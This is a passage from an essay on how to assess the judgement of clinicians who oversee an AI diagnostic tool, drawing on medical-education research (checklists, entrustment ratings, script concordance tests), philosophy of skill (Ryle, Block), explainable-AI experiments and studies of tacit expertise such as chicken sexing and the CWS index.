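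A 20-item checklist for a patient with a headache might give one mark for each question asked. After four questions, an experienced doctor learns that the pain reached its worst within seconds. She suspects a bleed and asks only the six further questions that could change her mind, so she scores 10. A student who asks all 20 questions without noticing which answer mattered scores 20. The student scores higher because the checklist measures only coverage, while part of expertise is knowing which questions to leave out.

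Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings in an examination of 53 surgical trainees with one to six years of training. The trainees performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations, and two qualified surgeons marked each station. One surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating. Reliability across the stations was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist, and 0.85 for the global ratings alone. Checklist scores accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the trainees' level of training, and adding the global ratings raised this to 71 per cent.

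Level of training is only a proxy for skill, and examiners might have given higher ratings to trainees they guessed were senior. But Regehr and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations, which makes this bias a less likely explanation.

Other studies are more favorable to checklists. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* reports agreement between raters above 0.9 for both methods in simulated emergencies with children, and scores on both rose with training. A 2015 review of 45 studies by Ilgen and colleagues also concluded that the evidence for checklists was stronger than earlier work had suggested. A well-designed checklist can therefore measure progress, at least among trainees, but the reversal that Hodges and colleagues found is a reason to be cautious about using one to rank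 experts.

Checklists also depend on expert opinion. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* points out that the doctors who write them often disagree about which items to include and how to weight them. A checklist applies one group's judgement to every candidate in the same way, which works best for steps nobody should skip, such as confirming that the scan on screen is the right patient's.

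### How much supervision does this person need?

Global ratings can be vague, since one examiner's "good" may be another's "very good". In 2005, medical educators began to use *entrustable professional activities*, which are pieces of work that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee. In an *entrustment decision*, the supervisor decides how much supervision the trainee needs for one of these activities. Senior doctors already have to make such decisions every day.

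The wording can refer to past or future work. *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* describes a retrospective scale that runs from "I had to perform the procedure" to "I didn't need to be there". On a prospective scale, the supervisor says what the trainee may do next time. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) examines a five-level scale used in ear, nose and throat departments across Taiwan. The right-hand column adapts that scale to the radiologist.

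| Level | Taiwanese scale | Overseeing the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes without taking part | Watches a colleague check the tool's output |
| 2 | Works under direct supervision | Decides on each scan with a senior colleague beside her |
| 3 | Works under indirect supervision | Decides alone, with a senior colleague on call |
| 4 | Works independently | Decides alone, with only routine audits |
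| 5 | Supervises juniors | Checks how other radiologists oversee the tool |

*Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) proposes adding "trusted" as a new top level of Miller's pyramid, because trusting a trainee to work alone means more than having seen her do the work well. The supervisor also accepts a risk and judges that she has enough experience to cope with the unexpected. This is helpful for assessing people who oversee AI, because a hospital most needs their good judgement in rare cases that a test may not include.

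*Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (Kleijer, Pool and colleagues, 2026) lists capability, integrity, reliability, humility and agency among the qualities that influence entrustment decisions. Humility includes asking for help, which the scoring of the Gemini fact-checkers penalized by counting "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. Integrity matters for the radiologist who can spot a bleed but doesn't bother to look. The drawback is that entrustment decisions also depend on the supervisor, and a nervous one may keep a trainee at level 3 when a more relaxed one would choose level 4.

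### Many small judgements

*Programmatic assessment* bases important decisions on many such judgements, none of which decides anything alone. *Assessment Fit for (More Than One) Purpose* reports that van der Vleuten, who developed the approach, often compared single assessments to the pixels in a picture. *On the issue of costs in programmatic assessment* (van der Vleuten and Heeneman, 2016) explains that each assessment gives the trainee feedback but has no pass mark, and that a mentor helps her to use the feedback. A committee independent of the trainee and her mentor later decides whether she can progress. It compares information from different sources, records how it reached its decision, and needs more information when more is at stake.

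Chen and colleagues show how much the number and spread of judgements matter. They analysed 45,526 entrustment ratings that 448 senior doctors gave to 466 trainees in 35 training programmes. Differences between trainees accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation. About 21 per cent came from differences between raters, split almost equally between their general strictness and their views of particular trainees. A further 40 per cent came from the individual encounter or other causes that the analysis could not separate.

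To estimate how far an average rating reflects the trainee, Chen and colleagues use a coefficient called *phi*:

phi = variance between trainees / (variance between trainees + error variance)

The variance between trainees was 0.32 and the error variance for a single rating was 0.86, so phi, the share of total variance due to differences between trainees, was 0.32 / 1.18, or 0.27. Averaging ratings across more raters, activities and workplaces reduces the error from each of these sources. With 30 ratings from six raters, covering six activities and four workplaces, the error variance falls to about 0.08 and phi rises to 0.80.

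With the same figures, Phi is only about 0.52 if all 30 ratings come from one supervisor. Six raters reduce the error due to the rater from 0.25 to about 0.04, but with one rater it stays at 0.25 however many ratings she gives. A hospital that relies on a radiologist's line manager would have this problem even if the manager watched the radiologist every week.

These results probably overstate how well the ratings would separate colleagues at a similar stage, because the trainees ranged from the first to the last year of specialist training and some of the variation between them reflects seniority. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the ratings predicted patient outcomes, so their results show that the averages are fairly stable but not that they measure competence.

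### Scoring against a spread of opinion

Entrustment ratings require someone to observe the work. The *script concordance test* instead records expert opinion in an answer key that allows for disagreement among the experts. This makes it attractive for cases like the discharge letter, where no test such as a biopsy can show who was right.

Candidates read about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learn a new fact. They rate how the fact affects the proposal, from −2 (much less likely or suitable) to +2 (much more so). Suppose the AI tool reports that a bright spot on a scan is a small bleed, and the radiologist is inclined to agree. She then learns that a scan from three years ago shows the same spot. The examiners have already asked a panel of 20 experts this question. Twelve answered −2, six answered −1 and two answered 0.

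The most popular answer earns one point. Any other answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one, so −1 earns 6/12, or 0.5, and 0 earns 2/12, or 0.17. Both positive answers earn nothing.

There is some evidence that the scores reflect clinical experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 out of 100, compared with 64.9 for 105 students. Among larger groups, 584 fourth-year students averaged 68.9 and 598 third-year students averaged 64.0. Scores varied widely within each year, so many third-year students outscored many fourth-years.

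Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) raise more serious problems in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*. They argue that the scoring creates logical inconsistencies. For example, a panel of 20 might split, with nine experts answering −1, eight answering +1 and three answering 0. Someone who thinks the new fact counts against the diagnosis then gets full marks, and someone who thinks it counts in favour gets 0.89, although they contradict each other.

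Lineberry and colleagues also reanalysed one test and found that a candidate with no medical knowledge could have outscored most of the people who took it by answering 0 to every question. Test designers can reduce the problem by including more questions where the panel prefers an extreme answer. Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020) balanced their questions for this reason in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*.

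Peyrony and colleagues gave French medical students a 30-question test on cardiology and emergency medicine and analysed the answers of 935. The test's internal consistency, a form of reliability, was between 0.43 and 0.53, too low for important decisions about individuals. Students who had done a placement in either subject did no better than those who hadn't.

The same answers also earned different scores depending on who sat on the panel. With panels of 20, the median score was 69.1 when trainee doctors set the key, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with more experienced ones. Peyrony and colleagues consider these differences small. But if the pass mark were 67, more than half of the students would pass with the trainees' key and fewer than half with the more experienced physicians' key.

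### When judges are wrong

Expert judges often disagree. *Workplace-based assessment* cites research in various fields in which the quirks of individual raters accounted for between 29 and more than 50 per cent of the variation in performance ratings. Using more raters helps, as the Taiwanese figures show, and so does training them. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, a study of a tool for assessing trainee doctors' teaching, training increased agreement between raters from 0.04 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

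Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because raters may share a bias, which averaging more ratings won't remove. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well but were too lenient and showed *halo effects*, where a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. Every assessor might overrate an articulate, confident radiologist for the same reason. *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it* raises a similar concern about doctors' shift handovers, which can sound excellent and still contain wrong information.

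Kleijer and colleagues question whether all disagreement between raters is error. Two supervisors may notice different things about a trainee, and both may be right. They distinguish this *legitimate subjectivity* from bias, such as a lower rating because of the trainee's race or gossip. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to numerical ratings. If one assessor gives a radiologist a 4 and another gives her a 2, nobody can tell from the scores whether one assessor is prejudiced or saw her on a harder shift. This is the best argument for written comments, which a committee can question and compare.

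Written comments and committees are expensive. Van der Vleuten and Heeneman admit this but think medical schools can pay for them by dropping other examinations. They also suggest that committees discuss only the doubtful cases. A hospital that wants to assess the staff who oversee its AI probably has no examinations to drop. If each radiologist were observed 30 times for 15 minutes, assessing 20 radiologists would take 150 hours of senior colleagues' time, not counting written comments and meetings.

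The objection about who counts as an expert is more fundamental. If experts are the people whom other experts recognise, a profession could pass on its mistakes indefinitely. This is a particular concern with AI oversight, because a judge may have read scans for 20 years but used the AI tool for only one. She may also share the automation bias of the colleagues she assesses, and approve when they accept a plausible but wrong output.

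Choosing assessors who do well on cases with known answers solves this problem. Regehr and colleagues did something similar for global ratings by comparing them with the finished operations. But expert assessment then relies on scored decisions to show that the experts are qualified to judge. Once they have shown this, they can assess cases that have no answer key.

### Are averaged ratings a metric?

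An average of expert ratings is a proxy for competence, so it is a metric in the ordinary sense. Chen and colleagues treat it as one when they calculate its error, and they acknowledge that this assumes the steps between levels are roughly equal. The assumption is debatable, since letting a radiologist work alone may be a much bigger step than asking her to supervise others.

An average of expert ratings differs from a catch rate or a count of clicks because no written rule tells the rater which behaviour earns a 4. As Kleijer and colleagues put it, the rater *is* the instrument. The only fixed rule is the one for combining the ratings, so the sceptics' argument that no finite set of rules defines good oversight doesn't apply directly. Sceptics who object only to fixed criteria therefore have much less reason to reject the average than those who reject every number.

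Averaging loses information. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 have the same average as three ratings of 3, but a hospital should ask why the first three raters disagreed. Programmatic assessment leaves this question to a committee, whose members read the comments before deciding. The committee is then forming an overall impression, and simple formulas have a long record of matching or beating such impressions, so caution is needed. One compromise is to calculate a provisional level from the ratings by a fixed rule and require the committee to give written reasons for changing it. The hospital could later check whether the changes were improvements.

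### Assessing an AI overseer

A hospital could adapt these methods to assess a radiologist who checks its AI tool. It would first divide her work into activities that it could entrust to her separately, such as checking the tool's results on head injuries and on scans taken after surgery.

Several assessors would then review her case files. She and the tool would have agreed and been right on most scans in a random sample, so the hospital should add all of her recent overrides and some cases where the tool was uncertain. Assessors would see what she saw at the time, but not her name or the patient's later results, because knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge a decision fairly. They would write down their own decision before seeing hers, then assign a level and explain it in a few sentences. The hospital could also check the assessors by including some scans with known answers.

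Observed sessions would show what the files don't record, such as whether she looks at the scan before the tool's result and whether she calls a colleague when she is unsure. The assessor could also ask what she would have done if the tool had given a different probability, though her answers might not fully reveal her thinking. People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so short visits by different colleagues over several months would be better than one full day.

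Finally, a committee that excluded her line manager would choose a level of supervision for each activity. It might let her check head injuries independently but require a senior colleague on call for scans taken after surgery. The decision would expire when the hospital installed a new version of the tool, because her colleagues would have judged her work with the old one.

Chen and colleagues warn against applying their numbers outside their own specialty and country, so the hospital would have to find out how many ratings and assessors it needs. Thirty ratings from six assessors is a reasonable first guess for a large department. A hospital with four radiologists would have to borrow assessors from another hospital that uses the same tool.

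## Whether the same score can hide different judgement

A hospital could give the same score to a radiologist who checks the AI tool and one who doesn't. The radiologist in the earlier example reviewed 100 head scans and overrode the tool on nine. A second reviewer sees the same scans and gives the same first answers. He then accepts the tool's conclusion unless its output carries a warning that a field in the patient's record is missing, in which case he keeps his own answer. By chance, the warning appears on exactly the nine scans that the first radiologist overrode.

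His final answers therefore match hers on all 100 scans. The agreement rates, switching rates, RAIR and RSR in Raees and Papangelis's review come out the same too, because researchers calculate them all from the first answers, the tool's answers and the final answers. Then a software update removes the warning. If the same scans came round again, the radiologist's results would not change, but his would:

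| Result on the 100 scans | Radiologist, before and after | Second reviewer, after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors overridden | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Right outputs overridden | 5 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| RAIR | 0.75 | 1 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 79% | 80% |

He now catches none of the tool's errors, yet his accuracy has gone up by a point because the tool alone does slightly better than he did. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement. But if a missed tool error is four times as bad as a needless override, as assumed earlier, the harm rises from 69 units (16 × 4 + 5) to 80 (20 × 4).

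### Many ways to produce one record

The same scores could plausibly arise by chance, because they depend only on the totals. If the warning fell at random on nine of the 30 scans where the tool contradicted the radiologist, it would hit four tool errors and five correct outputs about 23 per cent of the time, and any such set would give him identical scores. The chance of its hitting the same nine scans that he overrode would be about one in 14 million, but identical scores don't require that.

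The general argument doesn't depend on luck at all:

1. Any test records a finite number of decisions.
2. Many different ways of deciding would produce exactly those decisions, and some of them would lead to different decisions on other scans.
3. So the record alone can't establish how the reviewer decided.

Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Wittgenstein's pupil, whose early sums fitted more than one rule for continuing the series, is a case of it.

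Gilbert Ryle argues in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that no single performance proves skill, because accident or habit could have produced it. Two boys may give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, though one has worked it out and the other is reciting it while thinking about cricket. A drunk chess player may make the one move that upsets his opponent's plan.

Ryle denies that the difference is a hidden mental event behind the skilled act. He thinks a skill is a *disposition*, a tendency to act in certain ways in certain conditions. Glass is brittle even if nobody ever strikes it, because it would break if they did. Ryle calls brittleness "single-track" because it shows itself in only one way, whereas a skill shows itself in indefinitely many. To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by luck, we see how he shoots when the wind strengthens or the target moves, whether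 he checks his breathing, and whether he can advise the man next to him.

On this account, the two reviewers differ in an ordinary, discoverable way. He overrides only when he sees the warning, while her disposition would show itself in many kinds of case. The 100 scans didn't reveal the difference because they never separated the warning from anything else.

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, so even a complete account of what someone would do in every case doesn't settle whether they are intelligent. He imagines a machine that answers typed questions for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's replies make sense. Whatever the questioner types, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would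 always reply sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the list did all the thinking.

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block considers a rough estimate that it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. That reply works against a definition, but the machine is of little practical concern to a hospital. A single picture of 512 by 512 cells, each black or white, has about 10^78,913 possible versions, so no radiologist is working from a list of all possible scans. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes the argument even in principle, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, bears on whether it is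 intelligent.

In another of Block's examples, which is much closer to real work, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so he seems brilliant without understanding the game. A reviewer could do the same by using his phone to send every scan to a second AI program and copying its answer. Taking away his phone would expose him, but changing the scans would not, because the second program would respond to the changes.

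### Varying the cases

People who favour metrics can accept the argument from finite records and still reply, following Ryle, that competence is a pattern across possible cases. The remedy is then to choose cases where different ways of deciding give different answers.

Removing a cue, here the warning, can show the difference between the two reviewers. Without it, the second reviewer follows the tool every time it contradicts him. The radiologist follows it 70 per cent of the time, so the chance that she would do so on ten contradictions in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. Ten contradictions would usually be enough to tell the two apart, and at her rate that means about 33 ordinary scans.

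Knowing which cue to remove is difficult. Searching the log for features that predict his overrides would turn up the warning, but so would searching for features that predict hers, since she overrode the AI on the same nine scans. Only changing the warning can distinguish the two reviewers. A hospital could routinely hide or move features of an output that a reviewer might use as a shortcut, but it would first have to anticipate which ones.

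People can make the same override for different reasons, and relying on a cue to do so isn't always a fault. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. Some overrode the AI because they had a strong view of the answer, some because they found that its explanation gave weight to the wrong features, and some because they saw signs that the case was beyond its abilities. Most participants had worked with AI often, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual, so the study is weak evidence of how common each reason is.

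The second reviewer uses a crude version of the last route. If missing fields made the tool less accurate, he would be right to pay attention to the warning. He could point out that the tool was wrong on 4 of the 9 scans with a warning and on 16 of the other 91. But he has no other way to notice an error.

The earlier test, which changes one relevant fact by mentioning blood thinners, would miss the difference between the two reviewers if the hospital looked only at their first answers. He reads scans as well as she does, so his first answer would change along with hers. He then drops his own answer in favour of the tool's, so the difference would show in the final answers.

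A sharper test changes a fact that bears on the tool's reliability. Suppose again that the tool misreads scans from one ageing machine. After each reviewer gives a first answer, the screen shows either that machine's name or another's. A radiologist who knows about the fault should be more willing to keep her answer when she sees the old machine's name, while the other reviewer would ignore the name. If she ignored it too, either she didn't know about the fault or she hadn't used what she knew. The hospital could find out which by briefing her on the fault and repeating the test.

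Both reviewers would probably pass the earlier test of changing an irrelevant fact, the patient's name. The one who relies on the warning would pass perfectly, because he ignores nearly everything else. Ignoring irrelevant details is evidence of judgement only in someone who also responds to relevant ones. He would fail if the irrelevant detail were the warning itself. If it appeared on outputs at random, he would rely on his own judgement for those scans and be right 70 per cent of the time, when accepting the tool's output would make him right 80 per cent of the time.

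A test could pair a right answer with a wrong explanation. For example, the tool could correctly report a bleed but highlight the wrong side of the brain. A reviewer who checks should accept the finding and correct the location. A reviewer who doesn't check would accept both, and a surgeon could then read a report that points to the wrong side. Every reliance metric would score the two decisions as equally right, because both reviewers accepted the correct finding.

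Explanations may often persuade people who haven't checked them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the explanations that didn't help people override wrong advice still raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Accepting a right answer with a good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the person checked it.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested wrong explanations directly in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI stands for "explainable AI"). They had 136 people identify birds in 12 pictures each, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. Half of the answers and half of the explanations were wrong, in every combination. As the explanation, some participants read a sentence describing the bird, and others saw the three most similar pictures from the AI's training data. The pictures counted as a wrong explanation if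 at least two showed a species other than the one the AI had named.

A screening quiz divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Across picture and written explanations, non-experts were right about 49 per cent of the time when the explanation was correct and 40 per cent when it was wrong. When they had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 91 per cent of the time if the pictures matched it and 65 per cent if they didn't. With correct and incorrect written explanations, the figures were 89 and 86 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps they could see that three pictures showed the wrong bird but didn't know enough to spot the mistakes in a sentence about its belly and head.

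These results show a problem with scoring the test. A participant who rejects a right answer because the pictures in the explanation don't fit it has checked more carefully than one who accepts it without looking, but she loses the mark. To avoid this, reviewers would have to judge separately whether the tool's answer is right and whether its explanation supports it.

The experts' results are less encouraging than they look. When experts had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57 per cent of the time if the pictures were inconsistent with the AI's answer, against 29 per cent if they fitted it. This difference doesn't necessarily show that the experts noticed bad explanations, because in about 60 per cent of the cases where both the answer and the pictures were wrong, the pictures showed the bird's true species. For example, the AI might call a Tennessee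 warbler an orange-crowned warbler and then display three Tennessee warblers. An expert may have kept her answer because the pictures confirmed it. A test for radiologists should use wrong explanations that don't reveal the right answer.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that experiments of this kind compare correct explanations only with plainly misleading ones, but a real tool's explanation may be slightly wrong. It also describes an experiment on recognising architectural styles in which wrong written explanations left people worse at the task when they later worked alone. A hospital that tests staff this way should therefore tell them afterwards which explanations were wrong. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report in *Imperfections of XAI* that people's cognitive style, such as a preference for words or pictures, affects how they decide with different kinds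 of explanation. A radiologist tested on written explanations might do better or worse with the highlights she sees at work.

### What the variations leave over

After all these tests, two kinds of doubt remain. One concerns cases that nobody thought to include. If a reviewer handles 100 varied, randomly chosen cases without a failure, her true failure rate on similar cases could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The hospital can learn very little from that figure about how she would handle a new kind of case. This doubt matters for preventing harm, and it is a practical reason to care how a reviewer decides. Someone who knew about the second reviewer's rule could have predicted, before the update, that his performance would collapse.

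Block raises the other doubt, that two reviewers might respond identically in every possible case while something different goes on inside them. By definition this difference never changes a report, so it can't hurt a patient.

The difference in judgement may still matter for responsibility. Ryle observes that a well-regulated clock keeps good time but earns no credit for it, because intelligence means applying standards as well as meeting them. On the original 100 scans, both reviewers let the same 16 errors through. The radiologist considered the evidence and got it wrong, while the other reviewer never considered it. A patient harmed by one of those errors has a different complaint against each of them, despite the same scores and outcomes. The variations help show which complaint is likely to be justified. If two reviewers would behave alike in every case, and no other evidence, such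 as a phone full of copied answers, distinguished them, a hospital would have no fair basis for treating them differently, even if a philosopher were sure that only one was really judging.

### An experiment that would narrow the dispute

A useful experiment would test whether anything beyond varied cases helps predict who will fail. Practising radiologists would first review scans with an AI tool whose warnings sometimes signal real errors, giving their own answer before seeing the tool's. The researchers would pair radiologists whose reliance scores are nearly identical, as the two reviewers' are, then put everyone through the four variations. Separately, experienced assessors would watch each radiologist think aloud over a few scans and predict how she would cope with an unfamiliar fault.

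Some months later, the researchers would seed a kind of error that none of the variations had covered, for example by having the tool miss bleeds in patients with metal implants. People who favour metrics should expect the variation scores to predict who catches it, and the assessors' predictions to add little. Sceptics should expect the assessors to pick out the weaker member of a pair even when the two had matched on both the original scores and the variations. Neither result would refute Block's argument, which is about what intelligence is.

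The experiment would need 500 scans per person to collect 50 in which the radiologist starts out right and the tool is wrong, since at the rates in the example only 10 scans in 100 are like this. Raising the tool's error rate to one in two would cut the total to about 200, but radiologists who see that many errors would probably become more suspicious than they are on an ordinary shift. It would be better to keep errors fairly rare and spread the scans over several months.

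## Whether tacit skill shows in behaviour

A radiologist who overrides an AI tool because a scan "looked off" may have a skill that she can't describe. Her hospital might want to know whether she has it before relying on her hunches. A philosopher might also want to know what using it is like for her, such as whether she feels uneasy or simply sees the bleed. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A count of her correct decisions could fully measure what she can do without showing how it feels. Researchers have had much more success detecting skills than studying the experience of using them.

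### Sorting chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, because the males eat feed and never lay. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy, looking at a pinhead-sized bump on each for about half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports their claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One sexer in Horsey's paper, quoted in Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, recalled a colleague telling him, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

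Cutting a chick open reveals its sex, so we can check sexers' skill without relying on their own account of it. One hatchery in the 1960s paid 1 cent for each correct answer and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97 per cent of the time to earn anything.

In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what the sexers were looking at. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in 18 photographs. They noticed that the bump was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females, and Carlson agreed. They then wrote a page of instructions that took about a minute to read.

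People with no experience averaged 60.5 per cent on the photographs before reading the instructions and 84 per cent afterwards. Others who took the test twice without instructions did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals averaged 72 per cent on the same photographs. The instructed novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. The correlation between the novices' and professionals' accuracy across the photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the instructions described much of what the professionals were using.

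A minute of reading doesn't make anyone a professional, though. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and weighting them by how often each type occurs raises the professionals' expected accuracy to 84 per cent and the novices' to 90. Professionals can also press on a live chick to make the shape clearer. But the experiment shows that a seemingly mysterious skill can depend on a cue that an outsider can find and describe. At least part of the sexers' knowledge was tacit only because nobody had written it down. None of them remembered seeing such a diagram in training, when they had practised on live birds that an expert then checked.

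### Finding out what experts notice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson developed the expert-performance approach, a general method for studying expertise. Researchers first look for people who repeatedly perform better than others, and test them on tasks that represent the real work, such as choosing a move in a position from an actual chess game. They then study how the experts do it, for example by asking them to think aloud, and how they acquired the ability. Chess grand masters tend to spot the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often don't consider the best ones.

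Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that some researchers instead identify experts by asking their peers. Ericsson's approach is safer for choosing overseers, because colleagues may admire a radiologist for her confidence rather than her skill.

In the psychologist Gary Klein's critical decision interview, the interviewer asks an expert to recall a difficult real case and reconstructs the order of events with her. For each decision, the interviewer then asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen and what would have changed her mind.

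Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe how Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit about specific incidents. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. The interviews revealed a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers used to create a training programme.

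This method relies on memory, and a nurse may remember the baby she was right about and forget three false alarms. Kahneman and Klein also caution that researchers can't expect people to explain their decisions accurately, and they use the interviews to infer how people decide. Interviews are therefore better at suggesting cues than at proving that anyone uses them. If radiologists said the tool seems less reliable near the base of the skull, a hospital could check whether they use that cue by testing them on scans with errors there and elsewhere.

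### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying mistakes in intuitive judgement, while Klein mostly studied its successes. They expected to disagree, but both accepted Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. A child recognises a dog in much the same way, without being able to say how.

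This account implies that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough opportunity, with good feedback, to learn them. An experienced fire commander's feeling that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions better than a trader's feeling about a share price, since any public information that predicted the price would already have affected it. Expertise can also vary between tasks in the same job. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

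In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

A radiologist's ability to read head scans probably meets both conditions, since bleeds leave visible signs and later scans or surgery often show who was right. Her hunches about when the AI tool is wrong may not meet them, because the tool's errors may be rare and an update can change where they occur. If she and the tool both miss a bleed and nobody looks at the scan again, she will count the case as another success for the tool. Years of such experience could make her more confident in the tool without making her better at checking it. Seeded errors would help if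 the hospital told her promptly which ones she had missed.

### Scoring judges without an answer key

Ericsson's approach needs tasks with known answers. For work without them, David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that experts must be able to tell different cases apart and must treat similar cases similarly. The index combines the two:

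CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Suppose three reviewers each see four scans twice, some weeks apart, and rate the likelihood of a bleed from 0 to 10. Only scans 3 and 4 show a bleed. One reviewer studies the scans carefully, one is erratic, and one bases the ratings on the patient's age, although the two oldest patients have no bleed.

| Scan | Bleed | Careful reviewer | Erratic reviewer | Reviewer who goes by age |
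|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1, 2 | 2, 6 | 9, 8 |
| 2 | No | 3, 2 | 5, 1 | 7, 8 |
| 3 | Yes | 7, 8 | 4, 8 | 3, 2 |
| 4 | Yes | 9, 8 | 9, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Discrimination | | 24.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 |
| Inconsistency | | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| CWS | | 49.3 | 0.8 | 49.3 |

The careful reviewer's average ratings for the four scans are 1.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 8.5, and her overall average is 5. The squared distances from 5 sum to 37. Multiplying by the two ratings per scan and dividing by 3, one less than the number of scans, gives a discrimination of 24.7. Her two ratings of each scan differ by 1, which contributes 0.5 per scan, or 2 in total. Dividing by the four scans gives an inconsistency of 0.5.

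The reviewer who goes by age gets the same excellent score, even though he rates both bleeds as the least likely. The erratic reviewer scores badly, even though he rates the bleeds higher on average. In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) acknowledge that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can score well on the index, and they consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

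This weakness is a particular problem when measuring oversight of AI. If the tool's probability is on the screen both times a reviewer rates a case, and he copies it, his inconsistency will be 0 and his CWS infinite. The most over-reliant reviewer will therefore look like the greatest expert. A hospital could avoid this by applying the index only to ratings that reviewers give without seeing the tool's output.

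Weiss and colleagues tested whether the CWS index ranked people correctly on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine positions. Rankings by the index and by accuracy correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. The golf result is impressive because the index used only how far the ball travelled, not where the target was. But ranking people by how closely they agreed with the group's average answer did better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. Agreement would be a poor guide, though, in a department where everyone defers to the tool.

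Other results are mixed. Weiss and colleagues report that in simulated air traffic control, CWS kept rising with training after accident counts had stopped falling. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins found no relationship between CWS and flight experience when qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in weather scenarios. The qualified pilots discriminated best between scenarios, and the geography students were the most consistent.

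A low consistency score is still a useful warning, because inconsistency makes judgement less accurate. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, who built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because they applied each clinician's approach without the inconsistency. A radiologist who calls the same scan clear in March and urgent in May needs attention, even if nobody knows which answer was right.

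### Passing for an insider

Asking people to rate scans can't test collective tacit knowledge, the kind that belongs to a group. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed the Imitation Game to investigate it. A judge who belongs to the group types questions to two hidden people, a real member and an outsider pretending to be one. The judge then guesses which is which and says how confident she is.

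In experiments that Collins, Evans and colleagues published in 2006, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and judges with normal colour vision had trouble telling them from people who really did. Colour-blind judges were better at catching people with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind. Collins and Evans explain this by immersion. Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colours, whereas few people with normal vision have heard much about being colour-blind.

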